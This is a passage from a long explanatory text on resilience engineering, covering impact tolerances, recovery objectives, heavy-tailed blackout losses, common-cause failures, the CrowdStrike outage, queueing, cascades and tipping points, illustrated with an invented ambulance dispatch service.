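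Every tolerance under this guidance includes a length of time and must hold even at peak times. Firms may add a quantity, such as a minimum share of normal capacity. As a minimum for water supply, Germany's civil protection office estimates that utilities should provide 50 litres per person per day in a crisis, according to Leštáková, Logan and colleagues (2023) in *Do Resilience Metrics of Water Distribution Systems Really Assess Resilience?* Cape Town restricted its residents to the same amount during the 2018 drought.

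A tolerance also depends on whose loss counts. The Prudential Regulation Authority is concerned with the soundness of firms, the protection of insurance policyholders and the stability of the financial system. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority also considers when a disruption would cause "intolerable harm" to clients, according to the definition quoted in Forvis Mazars' *Operational resilience*. A bank might survive a payments outage that leaves some customers unable to buy food, so one service can have two different tolerances. If the managers of the invented dispatch service asked only how long an outage the organisation could survive, they would set a tolerance too long for many patients to survive.

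Engineers then need targets for the individual systems behind the service. *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (Swanson, Bowen and colleagues, 2010) defines two. The recovery time objective is the longest a system may stay down before the effect on the work it supports becomes unacceptable. The recovery point objective is the time before the outage to which staff must be able to restore the data, which limits how much recent data they can lose.

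The recovery time objective normally has to be shorter than the tolerable downtime of the whole service, because people need time to catch up on the work once the system is running. *IS 0410 DR Capability Considerations*, from CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, adds a separate allowance for checking that the system and its data are sound. In the invented service, catching up takes twice as long as the outage. If managers want the queue gone within six hours of the start of an outage, the software has to be running again within two. If they mistakenly gave the cloud provider all six hours, the queue would not clear until 18 hours after the outage began.

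Data loss is simpler to calculate. If the invented service backs up its records every hour, an outage can erase the details of up to 50 calls. Backing up every ten minutes reduces that to about eight. Swanson and colleagues keep the recovery point separate from downtime, but the two are connected in a dispatch room because staff have to reconstruct lost records before they can trust the software. The Prudential Regulation Authority makes a related exception to its own deadlines, because continuing a service may do more harm than suspending it when a firm cannot be sure its data is correct. Similarly, dispatchers with an accurate paper list of crews should keep using it until the software has the right positions, even if the deadline passes.

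Faster recovery costs more. Swanson and colleagues contrast cheap tape backups, which suit systems that can stay down for a long time, with expensive mirrored systems that take over at once. They suggest plotting the cost of disruption, which rises with the length of the outage, and the cost of the recovery system, which falls as managers allow more time. They treat the point where the curves cross as the optimum. This is only a rough guide, because total cost is lowest where the last hour of extra speed costs as much as it saves, which may not be where the curves cross. In the invented service, delay rises with the square of the outage's length. If the cost of recovery were inversely proportional to the time allowed, the cheapest recovery time would be about a fifth shorter than the one at the crossing point.

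An organisation pays for a recovery system every year, but outages happen only occasionally. To compare that expense with the losses from outages, managers would usually multiply the number of outages a year by the average loss per outage, but in some systems they cannot get a usable average from past records.

### Why average losses mislead

Many kinds of large loss roughly follow the power law that Helbing associated with strongly connected systems, in which very large losses are more likely when the exponent *α* is smaller. If *α* is greater than 1, losses above a given threshold average *α*/(*α* − 1) times that threshold, which is twice the threshold when *α* is 2 and eleven times when it is 1.1. If *α* is 1 or less, there is no finite average. The variance, which determines how far an estimate of the average is likely to be off, is infinite whenever *α* is 2 or less.

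Power cuts are well inside this range. Ahmad and Dobson (2025), in *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost*, studied records from five US utilities covering 6 to 17 years. They grouped outages that overlapped in time into single events and estimated the cost to customers from the hours without power. The exponents ranged from 0.73 to 1.47, and four of the five were 1 or lower. With an exponent of 0.83, as at one of these utilities, about one large event in seven costs at least ten times the threshold and one in 46 costs at least a hundred times as much as the threshold, so there is no typical large blackout to plan for.

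The tail also depends on which measure of loss the analyst uses. For one utility, *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages* (2026) gives an exponent of 1.3 for the number of outages in an event and 0.83 for customer minutes lost. A utility that tracked only the number of outages would underestimate how extreme the effects on its customers can be.

Ahmad and Dobson (2026) make the average loss finite by capping losses at a month-long blackout of the whole utility, but a utility would still need an impractical amount of data to estimate that average. One utility would need about 160,000 large events to get the standard error down to 10 percent, which would take about 1,200 years at its current rate. The time required depends partly on the curve the researchers fit to the data. For the one heavily urban utility, it is around 450 years with a capped power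 law but only 20 with a capped lognormal curve. For the other four utilities, it exceeds a century with either curve.

To solve this, they divide the customer minutes lost in each large event by the threshold, take the natural logarithm, add up the results and divide by the number of years. This index needs only about 200 large events for the same relative accuracy, which the five utilities accumulate in one and a half to five years. Utilities can use it to tell whether a grid is improving and how much a particular cause, such as falling trees, contributes to large events.

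The index gets this stability by giving the largest events much less weight. A blackout 100 times the threshold adds 4.6 to it, while one 1,000 times the threshold adds 6.9, although customers lose ten times as many minutes. Using the index to measure total harm, or to decide how much to spend against the very worst events, would therefore be a mistake.

An impact tolerance avoids part of this difficulty. Estimating how often losses exceed a stated limit requires only a count of the events above it, and each event adds one to the count, however large it is. Managers can therefore estimate how often they will breach a limit within the range of past experience, even when they cannot estimate the average loss. For limits beyond anything on record, they have to extrapolate. Ahmad and Dobson accept that doing so is uncertain, but consider it more reasonable than assuming that the largest possible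 blackout has already happened.

### What resilience metrics leave out

Even a stable number may measure only a small part of resilience. Leštáková and colleagues screened 1,279 publications on water networks and, after adding some they already knew, identified 59 metrics whose inventors had presented them as measures of resilience. They compared these with the four functions that Hollnagel, who devised FRAM, considers necessary for resilience: monitoring, reacting, learning and anticipating. Fifty-seven of the 59 metrics covered only one function, and none covered all four. Thirty-four covered anticipating, 26 covered reacting, and only one each covered monitoring and learning.

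Todini's resilience index, one of the most widely used metrics, compares the surplus pressure available in a network with what users need. It can be calculated from a design before anything has failed, but it does not measure how quickly a crew would repair a burst main. A metric by Zhuang and colleagues divides the water delivered during a failure by the water that customers wanted, which is close to a performance curve. It reflects repair, but not whether the operators would do better next time. Only about 15 percent of the metrics were independent of the type of event. The rest were specific to one type, most often a broken pipe, and the reviewers suggest that such metrics really measure robustness to that type of event.

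The review's strict standard depends on Hollnagel's list, and the reviewers concede that sorting metrics into functions took some subjective judgement. A metric for reaction is still useful to someone who wants to improve reaction, and the reviewers propose calling it a reaction metric. By the same standard, the 480 call-hours in the invented dispatch service are a reaction metric. They don't measure how soon anyone would notice a failing server or whether staff would change anything afterwards.

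### Wildavsky's case for resilience

Learning, which the water metrics barely measure, is central to the best-known argument for putting recovery ahead of prevention. In *Anticipation versus resilience*, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky contrasted anticipation with resilience. Anticipation means trying to avoid predicted hazards, for instance by banning the sale of certain drugs. Resilience is the capacity to cope with unexpected dangers once they appear, and his example was a biomedical industry that can create new drugs for new diseases.

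Wildavsky argued that most predictions of danger are too vague or too wrong to act on, and that money spent on hazards that never arrive is no longer available for the one that does. In his view, general capacities such as knowledge, wealth and spare equipment are useful whatever happens. He also held that people learn to cope through practice, and that a society that prevents every small failure gets none. He called the cautious approach "trial without error" and thought it dangerous, because people who may not try anything until they have proved it safe never find out what is safe. The essay *Carrying the Fire* also quotes his description of anticipation as control "by a central mind", which ties his distrust of prediction to a distrust of central planning.

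He did say that anticipation is better when people know what will happen, when, how and how much, and act on that knowledge. These conditions are strict, but ordinary engineering sometimes comes close to meeting them. In the invented service, managers know that an outage would take the phone numbers of off-duty staff offline, and printing the list costs almost nothing, so they should print it without waiting to learn from experience. They cannot list every possible reason for losing the software, and the paper fallback is valuable because it works for nearly all of them.

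Trump, Florin and Linkov (2018) make a similar distinction in *IRGC resource guide on resilience (vol. 2)*. They regard conventional risk assessment as best where data is plentiful and the threats are well understood. Where systems are complex and interconnected, they would add an analysis of which functions cause the most damage when they fail. For example, fortifying every mile of coast against the strongest hurricanes would be prohibitively expensive, but a government can identify the functions a region most needs and help those recover quickly.

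The Three Mile Island accident was an early test of an argument Wildavsky had just published in an article, that taking no risks is the greatest risk of all. In a letter to the editor, Wildavsky (1979), in *Trial Without Error*, replied that the accident did not refute him, since it showed that risk is part of life. This is a fair answer to anyone who expects technology to be free of accidents, but it doesn't help a society decide how large an accident it should be willing to learn from.

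People can learn from a failure only if someone survives it, and those who learn are often not those who were harmed. *Searching for Safety*, by Wildavsky, draws on how plants, animals and the human body cope with danger. But a species can adapt while a great many of its members die, and a hospital cannot accept such losses among its patients. Heavy tails add to the problem because even a long run of small, instructive failures reveals little about the largest one. Wildavsky himself accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. His argument for learning from failure is strongest when failures are frequent, limited and reversible, and weakest when a single failure could make recovery impossible.

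### Layers of defence against irreversible loss

Human extinction is the extreme case of a failure from which nobody can learn. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), divide the defences against it into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting. Response keeps it from becoming global. Resilience, which they use in a narrower sense than usual, is humanity's ability to survive a global catastrophe and recover. For any given risk, the probability of extinction is

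*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

where *c* is the probability that a catastrophe happens, *g* the probability that it becomes global if it happens, and *e* the probability that it causes extinction if it becomes global.

With invented values of 10 percent for *c*, 20 percent for *g* and 5 percent for *e*, *p* is 0.1 percent, or one in a thousand. Halving any of the three factors halves *p*, but cutting a factor by a fixed number of percentage points lowers *p* more when that factor is smaller. Cutting *g* by four percentage points lowers *p* by a fifth, while cutting *e* by the same amount lowers it by four fifths. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend asking which factor a given budget could halve the most times.

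Their rule sometimes means abandoning a layer. A large asteroid strike does global damage almost immediately, so *g* is close to 100 percent and very hard to reduce. Money is better spent on detecting and deflecting asteroids, and on securing food supplies for afterwards. An epidemic spreads in many steps, so people have more chances to respond, and early action is worth far more than late action. Where all three layers have a reasonable chance of working, a large enough budget should be split among them, because the cheapest improvements to each eventually run out. A small budget may be best spent on one layer.

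The rule also counts only extinction. In the invented numbers, the great majority of catastrophes would not kill everyone. Halving *c* or *e* reduces the risk of extinction by the same amount, but only halving *c* also prevents half of all catastrophes. Anyone who cares about lesser disasters as well therefore has a reason to favour prevention when the costs are similar.

Recovery has received less attention than prevention. In *Adaptation to and Recovery from Global Catastrophe* (2013), Maher and Baum stress that survivors might live in small, isolated communities without trade, and would have to feed themselves and rebuild with whatever they had. How much it is worth spending on recovery depends on how likely a collapsed civilisation is to recover unaided, which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave as an open question. If it probably would not recover, stronger preparations for survivors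 could be among the most valuable measures available; otherwise, money should go to risks that could kill everyone in some other way.

Trump and colleagues report that Baum has also raised a concern about moral hazard, since people who expect to recover from a disaster may take less care to avoid one. In the formula, if shelters and food stores halved *e* but governments then took risks that doubled *c*, the probability of extinction would be unchanged and there would be twice as many catastrophes. Nobody knows whether the effect would be nearly that large. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they have not modelled interactions between layers, and since extinction has no precedent, there are no records from which to estimate them.

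A more common error is to treat the layers as independent. The formula is correct only if *g* and *e* are conditional probabilities, meaning that each is the chance that a layer fails when the layers before it have already failed. But analysts often test each layer on its own and multiply the results. If three layers each fail 10 percent of the time, this method gives a one in a thousand chance that all three fail.

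Now suppose that the failures share a cause. One day in ten, conditions are bad and each layer has a 55 percent chance of failing. On other days the chance is 5 percent. Each layer still fails 10 percent of the time overall, so testing the layers separately would not reveal the shared cause. But the chance that all three fail together is 0.1 × 0.55³ + 0.9 × 0.05³, or about 1.7 percent, which is roughly 17 times the 0.1 percent expected if the failures were independent. Once the first layer has failed, the day is probably a bad one, and the second layer's chance of failing rises from 10 percent to about 33 percent. If the second layer fails too, the third layer's chance of failing is over 50 percent.

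This changes where the effort should go. Almost all of the risk comes from bad days, so halving their number would cut the combined risk nearly in half, while making all three layers twice as reliable on ordinary days would cut it by less than 1 percent.

The worst accident in aviation history, at Tenerife in 1977, had a shared cause of this sort. A terrorist attack at another airport diverted aircraft to Tenerife, which became so congested that controllers could not keep taxiing aircraft off the runway, and two airliners collided. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the case to argue for addressing conditions that weaken many defences at once, such as poor international cooperation. They also warn against storing the plan for a power cut on a computer, since the power cut could make it inaccessible.

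## Absorbing shocks: spare capacity, backups, diversity and separation

Designers have five main ways to help a service absorb a shock. They can keep spare capacity for extra demand, duplicate parts that might fail, make the duplicates different from one another, divide the system so that damage in one section leaves the rest working, and arrange for the least important work to stop first. *Principles for Resilient Design* (Jackson, 2016) covers most of these in a catalogue of 14 primary and 20 supporting principles. Jackson describes most of them as heuristics that usually work, so he advises engineers to back up one principle with another. When US Airways Flight 1549 hit a flock of geese, its engines could not absorb the impact, but alternative sources of power and control kept the aircraft flyable. The pilot landed it on the Hudson River, and everyone on board survived, although the airline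 lost the aircraft.

### Spare capacity

Spare capacity absorbs surges in demand. The invented dispatch service receives 50 calls an hour and can handle 60, and a manager looking for savings might consider the difference wasteful. But calls arrive irregularly, so queues form even when the average is well below capacity. In the simplest model in queueing theory, with one server, random arrivals and random handling times, the average wait is the average handling time multiplied by *u*/(1 − *u*), where *u* is the share of capacity in use. If the invented control room worked like a single server that takes a minute per call, the waits would be as follows:

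| Calls per hour | Capacity in use | *u*/(1 − *u*) | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 70% | 2.3 | 2 min 20 s |
| 50 | 83% | 5 | 5 min |
| 54 | 90% | 9 | 9 min |
| 57 | 95% | 19 | 19 min |

A 14 percent increase in calls, from 50 to 57 an hour, nearly quadruples the wait. Having several people answer calls shortens the waits, but they still rise steeply as calls increase. With ten call-takers who each spend ten minutes on a call, the average wait would be about 3 minutes at 50 calls an hour and 17 minutes at 57. These are long-run averages, so a half-hour surge would lengthen waits by less than the table shows.

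The first small amount of spare capacity helps far more than the same amount added later. To handle 50 calls an hour at 95 percent use, the service needs a capacity of about 53, and at 90 percent it needs 56. Those three extra calls an hour cut the ratio from 19 to 9. Reaching 70 percent takes a capacity of 71, an increase about five times as large, which cuts the ratio only from 9 to 2.3. *Exploring System Resiliency and Supporting Design Methods* (Cusick, 2020) gives a similar example from a Bell System engineering handbook, in which extra telephone circuits reduce the share of blocked calls but each further gain is smaller and more expensive.

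A reserve also runs out. Yu, Schoon and colleagues (2020), in *Toward General Principles for Resilience Engineering*, give the example of US medical facilities, most of which must have enough backup power and water for the first 96 hours after the public supply fails. If the outage lasts longer, they need outside help. Reserves can also encourage people to take more risks. Levees keep out ordinary floods, so people build on the land behind them and forget what flooding was like. A rare flood that overtops the levee then does more damage.

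### Backups and shared causes

A backup can take over when a part fails. Suppose a part fails one time in a hundred when someone needs it, and its backup is equally reliable. If the failures are independent, the probability that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one in ten thousand. But the failures may not be independent, because two identical parts may share a design flaw, a room, a power supply or a technician who makes the same mistake on both.

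Engineers often allow for this with the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, explain that β is the fraction of a system's failures that come from a shared cause, and that the model assumes such a cause disables every copy. For two copies that each fail with probability *p*,

P(both fail) ≈ [(1 − *β*)*p*]² + *βp*

If *p* is 0.01 and a tenth of failures share a cause, the independent part is 0.000081 and the shared part is 0.001. The total is about 0.0011, eleven times the figure for independent systems. Adding a third identical copy reduces only the independent part:

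| Identical copies | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, if *β* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.00108 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.00100 |

The third copy removes about 7 percent of the remaining risk, whereas a manager who assumed independence would expect it to remove 99 percent.

A tenth is a plausible but high value for β. The checklist in IEC 61508, an international safety standard, gives values of 0.5 to 5 percent for the units that decide when to act, and 1 to 10 percent for sensors and devices such as valves. An older checklist by Humphreys gives 0.1 to 30 percent, depending on factors such as separation, similarity, procedures and training. Across that wider range, the chance that both copies fail varies from about 0.0001 to 0.003. Rausand and Lundteigen note complaints that the questions in IEC 61508 are ambiguous and the scores unexplained,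 so the value depends heavily on the engineer's judgement.

More frequent testing can help more than adding another copy. A standby generator may be broken for weeks before anyone tries to start it. If faults build up at a steady rate *λ* and tests at intervals of *τ* find all of them, the shared part of the formula becomes *βλτ*/2. Testing twice as often halves this part, and in this example lowers the chance that both copies fail from 0.0011 to about 0.0005. More frequent testing helps only with faults that a test can reveal.

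Records from US nuclear plants suggest that extra emergency generators help more than the beta-factor model implies, but much less than they would if failures were independent. Ma (2025), in *System Study*, combined industry failure data with models of 93 reactors to estimate the probability that emergency power would fail over 24 hours. The average was 0.0030 where a plant needed one generator out of two, 0.0013 for one out of three and 0.0004 for one out of four or more. If failures were independent, adding a third generator would have lowered the probability to about 0.00016, an eighth of the estimate for one out of three. Other differences between the plants, and the cooling and electrical equipment that the generators depend on, may explain some of that gap.

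The beta-factor model underestimates the benefit of third and fourth copies because a shared cause often leaves some copies working. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, list 405 common-cause events at US nuclear plants from 1997 to 2020, and class only 69 of them, about one in six, as complete. They favour a model that estimates separately how often two, three or more copies fail. Environmental causes such as debris, heat and fire are especially likely to affect several components, which is a good reason to put copies in different places. Common-cause events fell from 32.8 a year in 1997–2001 to 3.3 a year in 2017–2020, which leaves analysts with less data for their estimates.

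Identical copies of a program contain the same bugs, so the same input can crash all of them. Most models of shared failures rely on operating data, and little such data exists for software. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts the beta-factor model to software.

### The CrowdStrike failure

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running Windows. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. Airlines grounded flights, broadcasters went off the air, and people lost access to healthcare and banking, as Insurance Journal (2024) reported. The effects were widespread because many organisations running critical services used the same product. A hospital with two data centres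 could have lost both at once if both used CrowdStrike's software.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a template that defined 21 inputs when the code that used it supplied only 20. The company had released the template in February to detect a new kind of attack. In testing and in the first few live updates, the 21st field held a wildcard, which matches anything, so the program never looked up the missing value. The July update required a specific value in that field, so the program looked for the 21st input and read past the end of its list. Because the program ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, the whole computer crashed. An automatic validator had approved the update, but it used the same definition of 21 inputs, so it could not catch the mistake.

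The update was live for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Withdrawing it did not fix computers that had already crashed. By 29 July, ten days after the failure, about 99 percent of the usual number of Windows machines were connected to CrowdStrike again.

CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs, added a check on the length of the list, and began testing every field with specific values. It now releases these updates to progressively larger groups of machines and lets customers choose when and where to install them. If the first group had contained 1 percent of the affected machines, and the company had stopped when they crashed, about 85,000 computers would have failed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike had sent such updates quickly to protect customers against new attacks, and the last group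 now waits longer for that protection.

Microsoft said it would require security companies to release updates gradually, the journalist Eric Geller reported. In *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025), Microsoft announced a private preview of a way to run security products outside the kernel. A bug in one of these products should then do less damage, although every customer would still have the same bug. Another new feature, Quick Machine Recovery, lets a computer that cannot start look online for a repair. It is off by default on the Pro and Enterprise editions of Windows 11, so administrators have to enable it before the next outage. Miller (2025), in *Windows Quick Machine Recovery Could Alleviate Future CrowdStrike-Style Outages*, points out that it can apply a fix only once Microsoft has published one, and that it does not return the machine to an earlier state.

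### Diversity

A system with diverse parts can absorb a shock that would disable a set of identical ones. Yu and colleagues distinguish response diversity, in which parts do the same job but react differently to a shock, from functional diversity, in which parts do different jobs that complement one another. A town that has flood warnings, building codes and insurance as well as levees has functional diversity, so it still has some protection when water comes over the levees.

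A diverse backup can be less reliable than an identical one and still be the better choice. Suppose the alternative fails one time in 20, five times as often as the main system, but shares no causes of failure with it. The chance that both fail is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, less than half the 0.0011 for the identical pair. The paper cards in the invented dispatch service are slow, but no software bug can disable them. They still depend on the same telephones and power as the software.

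Differences among a system's parts can also keep a failure from becoming total. In models that Schweitzer describes, a slight worsening of conditions can take a network of very similar parts from no failures to complete collapse, because they all reach their limits together. If some parts can withstand more than others, the stronger ones survive and do not pass the failure on. He says that banks with enough capital to stay solvent end chains of bankruptcies in this way.

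The drawback of diversity is that staff have to learn, stock and maintain two kinds of equipment. Rausand and Lundteigen mention that some industries avoid diversity because the added complexity can lead to maintenance mistakes. Organisations can also easily spend money on diversity without getting it. A second cloud provider is of limited use if both providers run the same security software, or if the services on both depend on the same AI model.

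### Separation

Separation, or modularity, limits how much of a system one failure can damage. Suppose the invented dispatch service split its region between two control rooms with separate software, each receiving 25 calls an hour and able to handle 30. During an outage in one room, the queue would grow by 10 calls an hour instead of 20. But two systems would have about twice as many outages, so the average loss over many years would stay roughly the same. Separation helps by avoiding the worst case, which matters most when doubling the size of an outage more than doubles the harm.

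The split would also lengthen waits on ordinary days. Each room would still be 83 percent busy but would complete calls half as fast, so in the simple queueing model the average wait would double from 5 to 10 minutes. The two rooms could avoid much of this increase by passing calls to each other at busy times, as long as the link did not also let a software fault spread between them.

What passes through a link largely determines whether it is worth having. Yu and colleagues argue that compartments are useful where physical failures can spread, while open contact between people helps them share knowledge and recover sooner. Open links can also carry false information and computer viruses. For supply networks, Schweitzer recommends reducing dependence on vulnerable suppliers while adding links to alternative ones, so that a company becomes more separate from one source of trouble and better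 connected elsewhere. (Stopping a cascade that has already begun may take planned breaking points as well.)

### Shedding less important work

When a shock is too big to absorb, a service can protect its most important work by dropping the rest. Engineers call this graceful degradation. Cusick contrasts it with failure, since the system runs at a reduced level and then recovers. Yu and colleagues describe farmers who do this with irrigation water. The farmers take what they want when there is plenty, but as water runs short they take turns in a fixed order or in rotations of 12 or 24 hours.

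Staff at the invented dispatch service can in theory handle 30 of the 50 calls that arrive each hour. If no more than 30 are urgent, dispatchers can keep up with those by deferring the other calls or sending the callers elsewhere. If 35 are urgent, the queue of urgent calls grows by five an hour, however well staff sort them. The method also depends on honest sorting. If call-takers mark 45 of the 50 calls as urgent to be safe, dispatchers can't use the labels to decide which of those 45 to answer first.

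Deferring calls puts the patients ranked last at risk, because some of them will be sicker than they sounded. Managers therefore need to agree on the order of calls with doctors in advance and have someone call the deferred patients back. Most of the deferred work will still need doing after the outage, so the service will need spare capacity then.

### Do backups make dangerous systems safer?

*The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan's history of accidents and near misses involving US nuclear weapons, takes up Perrow's worry that safeguards add complexity. In 1968 a B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule, Greenland. Its crew had been watching the early-warning radar base there so that commanders could tell an attack on the base from a loss of communications. If the aircraft had crashed into the base, commanders would have lost contact with both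 and might have concluded that a war had started. Sagan also argued that backups hide faults, because the system keeps working after a part breaks, and that people take less care when they believe someone else is checking.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at Berkeley reached a more hopeful view by studying organisations that did dangerous work with few serious accidents, including US Navy aircraft carriers and air traffic control. On the carriers, several people watched each landing, and even junior sailors could stop one if they saw a problem. Authority followed rank in routine work but moved to the people with the most relevant knowledge when the pace increased. This partly answers Perrow, who saw no clear way to combine central command with local discretion. Yu and colleagues list redundancy among the traits that this research associates with high reliability, along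 with vigilance, distributed decisions and constant training through simulations. These organisations also try to minimise trial and error, contrary to Wildavsky's advice, because an error could be disastrous.

Both sides chose cases that limit what they can prove. The Berkeley group studied organisations with good records, so it could not tell whether organisations with worse records had the same habits. Sagan's near misses show that a backup can create a danger, but they give little idea of how often that happens, and none of them ended in nuclear war. Ma's figures are some evidence that more generators make emergency power more reliable, but his calculations leave out human error, which is much of what worried Sagan. The CrowdStrike failure supports Sagan more directly, since the product that crashed the computers was a safeguard and the fault had passed several rounds of checks.

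The practical differences are smaller, because the risk of hidden faults is a reason to test backups, not necessarily to remove them. If one of two identical systems breaks unnoticed, the chance of losing the service when it is needed rises about ninefold, from 0.0011 to 0.01, while customers see no change. Managers should therefore treat a broken backup as a failure and repair it promptly.

### Performance against resilience

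Most of these measures cost money, and Schweitzer sees a more basic conflict, arguing that systems that maximise performance tend to lose resilience. His main evidence is one open-source software project followed over ten years. As the project grew, a single manager began coordinating the work. Productivity rose, but the project came to depend on that person. Internal conflicts led to the manager's removal, which threatened the project's survival. It recovered with the work spread more evenly, though its performance stayed below the earlier peak.

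Schweitzer's other example is Deutsche Bahn, the German railway, which reduced its safety margins and fallback arrangements to improve its results before a planned sale of shares. Performance rose for a time and then collapsed, and rebuilding may take more than a decade. These cases show that the conflict can happen, but they are too few to establish that it is general. Schweitzer mentions a large-scale test of the idea but doesn't give its figures, and his graph of the trade-off is only a sketch.

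He also relies on the finding that each developer produces less as a team grows, which other researchers dispute. *Building Digital Societies as Ecosystems* (2026) reviews the argument and cites evidence from GitHub and Wikipedia that output grows faster than team size in small groups and levels off in large ones. If that is right, a small team that adds people could become both more productive and less dependent on any one member.

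Whether protection reduces performance depends on what counts as performance. If the invented dispatch service cut its capacity from 60 calls an hour to 52, each call would cost less to handle, but the delay from a four-hour outage would more than triple. Callers would also wait longer even on ordinary days, with the average wait rising from 5 minutes to about 29 in the simple queueing model. Some protection also requires few resources, such as the list-length check that would have prevented the CrowdStrike crash.

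Schweitzer's sketch allows for this, since performance and resilience rise together in a young organisation and start to conflict only once it has reached a good balance. His claim is most convincing for organisations past that point, because they have already made the cheap improvements. Managers have told him that pushing performance further is rational for them, because their pay depends on it and resilience has no accepted measure. A board could weaken that incentive by reviewing the average wait and the date of the last successful backup test alongside the cost per call.

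## Preventing sudden system-wide failure

Spare capacity, backups and separation let a system absorb larger shocks. When a shock exceeds what they can absorb, some systems lose service gradually as stress increases, while others collapse within minutes. A sudden collapse can come from failures that trigger more failures, from a shift between two stable states, or from an overload that keeps itself going. Designers can use simple mathematical models of each to look for ways to prevent it.

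### Cascades

Let *R* be the average number of failures that each failure in a cascade directly causes. One initial failure causes *R* more on average, those cause *R*², and so on. As long as *R* is below 1, the expected total is

1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ + … = 1/(1 − *R*)

| *R* | Average total failures | Standard deviation | First failures that cause no others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 61% |
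| 0.9 | 10 | 30 | 41% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 995 | 37% |

The last two columns assume that the number of further failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent random events. They show how little an operator can learn from small incidents. If *R* rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the share of faults that cause no further failures barely changes, but the average cascade becomes ten times as large. When *R* is above 1, a cascade can continue until no working parts are left, though many still stop early by chance. At *R* = 1.1, about 82 percent do, so a system can have a long record of harmless faults and still be capable of total collapse.

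The formula treats *R* as constant. Helbing considers systems in which *R* rises during the cascade because the damage uses up the resources needed for repair. His simulation has 2,500 nodes on a 50-by-50 grid whose edges wrap around. Most nodes have four neighbours, and a few also have a one-way link to a distant node, like a flight that carries an infection to another city. At each step, a healthy node has a 0.1 percent chance of failing on its own and an 8 percent chance of catching the failure from each failed neighbour. A failed node has a 40 percent chance of recovering, but only if a common budget holds the 80 units that recovery uses up. Every healthy node adds one unit to the budget per step. Helbing found that failures spread explosively once the budget runs out.

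A rough calculation from his parameters shows why. A failed node stays failed for about 2.5 steps, so it infects at most 4 × 0.08 × 2.5 = 0.8 others. A long-distance link adds up to 0.2. Repairs use an average of 32 units per failed node per step, which the healthy nodes can supply until about 76 nodes, or 3 percent of the system, have failed. Beyond that, the reserve shrinks. When it runs out, nodes stay failed for longer and infect more neighbours, which leaves fewer healthy nodes to supply repairs. Helbing concludes that people should try hard to stop cascades at the beginning, when the damage may not look threatening. He chose the parameters to illustrate the mechanism, so the 3 percent threshold does not apply to any real system.

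### Networks that depend on each other

A power grid needs communications to control it, and the communications network needs power. Buldyrev and colleagues analysed this kind of mutual dependence in 2010. In their model, every part of one network has a partner in the other, and a part works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main body of its own network. Damage to the grid cuts off some power stations, which disables their partners in the communications network. The communications network then breaks up further and disables more power stations.

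Let *p* be the fraction of parts that survive the initial damage, *k* the average number of links per part, and *P* the fraction still working at the end. For large networks with random links,

One network: *P* = *p*(1 − e^−*kP*^)

Two interdependent networks: *P* = *p*(1 − e^−*kP*^)²

The term in brackets is the chance that a part has at least one link to the working body of its network. It is squared in the second equation because the partner needs such a link too. With four links per part, the results are:

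| Parts surviving the initial damage | Still working in one network | Still working in two interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 65% | 56% |
| 65% | 59% | 46% |
| 62% | 55% | 37% |
| 61% | 54% | 0% |
| 30% | 9% | 0% |

A single network shrinks gradually as damage increases, but the interdependent pair goes from 37 percent to nothing when the initial damage rises by one percentage point.

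The model leaves out much of what matters in practice. Its parts are all alike and fail as soon as their partners do, whereas a telephone exchange with batteries can run for hours after losing power. It has no repair crews or operators, and it omits the electrical flows that can overload equipment far from the original fault. Helbing warns that most of the science of large networks covers special, sparse or unchanging ones, and that people may change their behaviour during a crisis. Schweitzer adds that nobody has comprehensively described how different layers of society, particularly politics, affect one another. For example, within days of the 2011 tsunami disabling three reactors at Fukushima in Japan, Germany had shut seven of its own nuclear plants. These models are therefore better at identifying dangerous features, such as two-way dependence without backup, than at predicting how much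 damage a particular grid can take.

### Tipping between two stable states

A system can also have two states that each tend to persist, like the two valleys in Holling's picture of a rolling ball. The simplest equation for this is

d*x*/d*t* = *x* − *x*³ − *s*

Here *x* is the condition of the system, near 1 when it works well and near −1 when it has failed, and *s* is the stress on it. The system is at rest when *x* − *x*³ = *s*. Under moderate stress, it has three resting points: a working state, a failed state and an unstable state between them.

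| Stress *s* | Working state | Ridge | Failed state | Shock needed to tip the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.21 | −1.09 | 0.67 |
| 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.34 | −1.13 | 0.45 |
| 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.52 | −1.15 | 0.11 |
| 0.40 | None | None | −1.16 | None |

As stress rises from 0 to 0.38, performance falls by little more than a third, but the shock needed to tip the system falls by almost nine tenths. A manager who watches only performance would miss most of the danger. The system also recovers more slowly from small disturbances as it nears the tipping point, and some statistical early warnings are based on this. The working state and the ridge meet and disappear at a stress of 2/(3√3), or about 0.385, a point mathematicians call a fold. With any more stress, the system drops to the failed state even without a shock.

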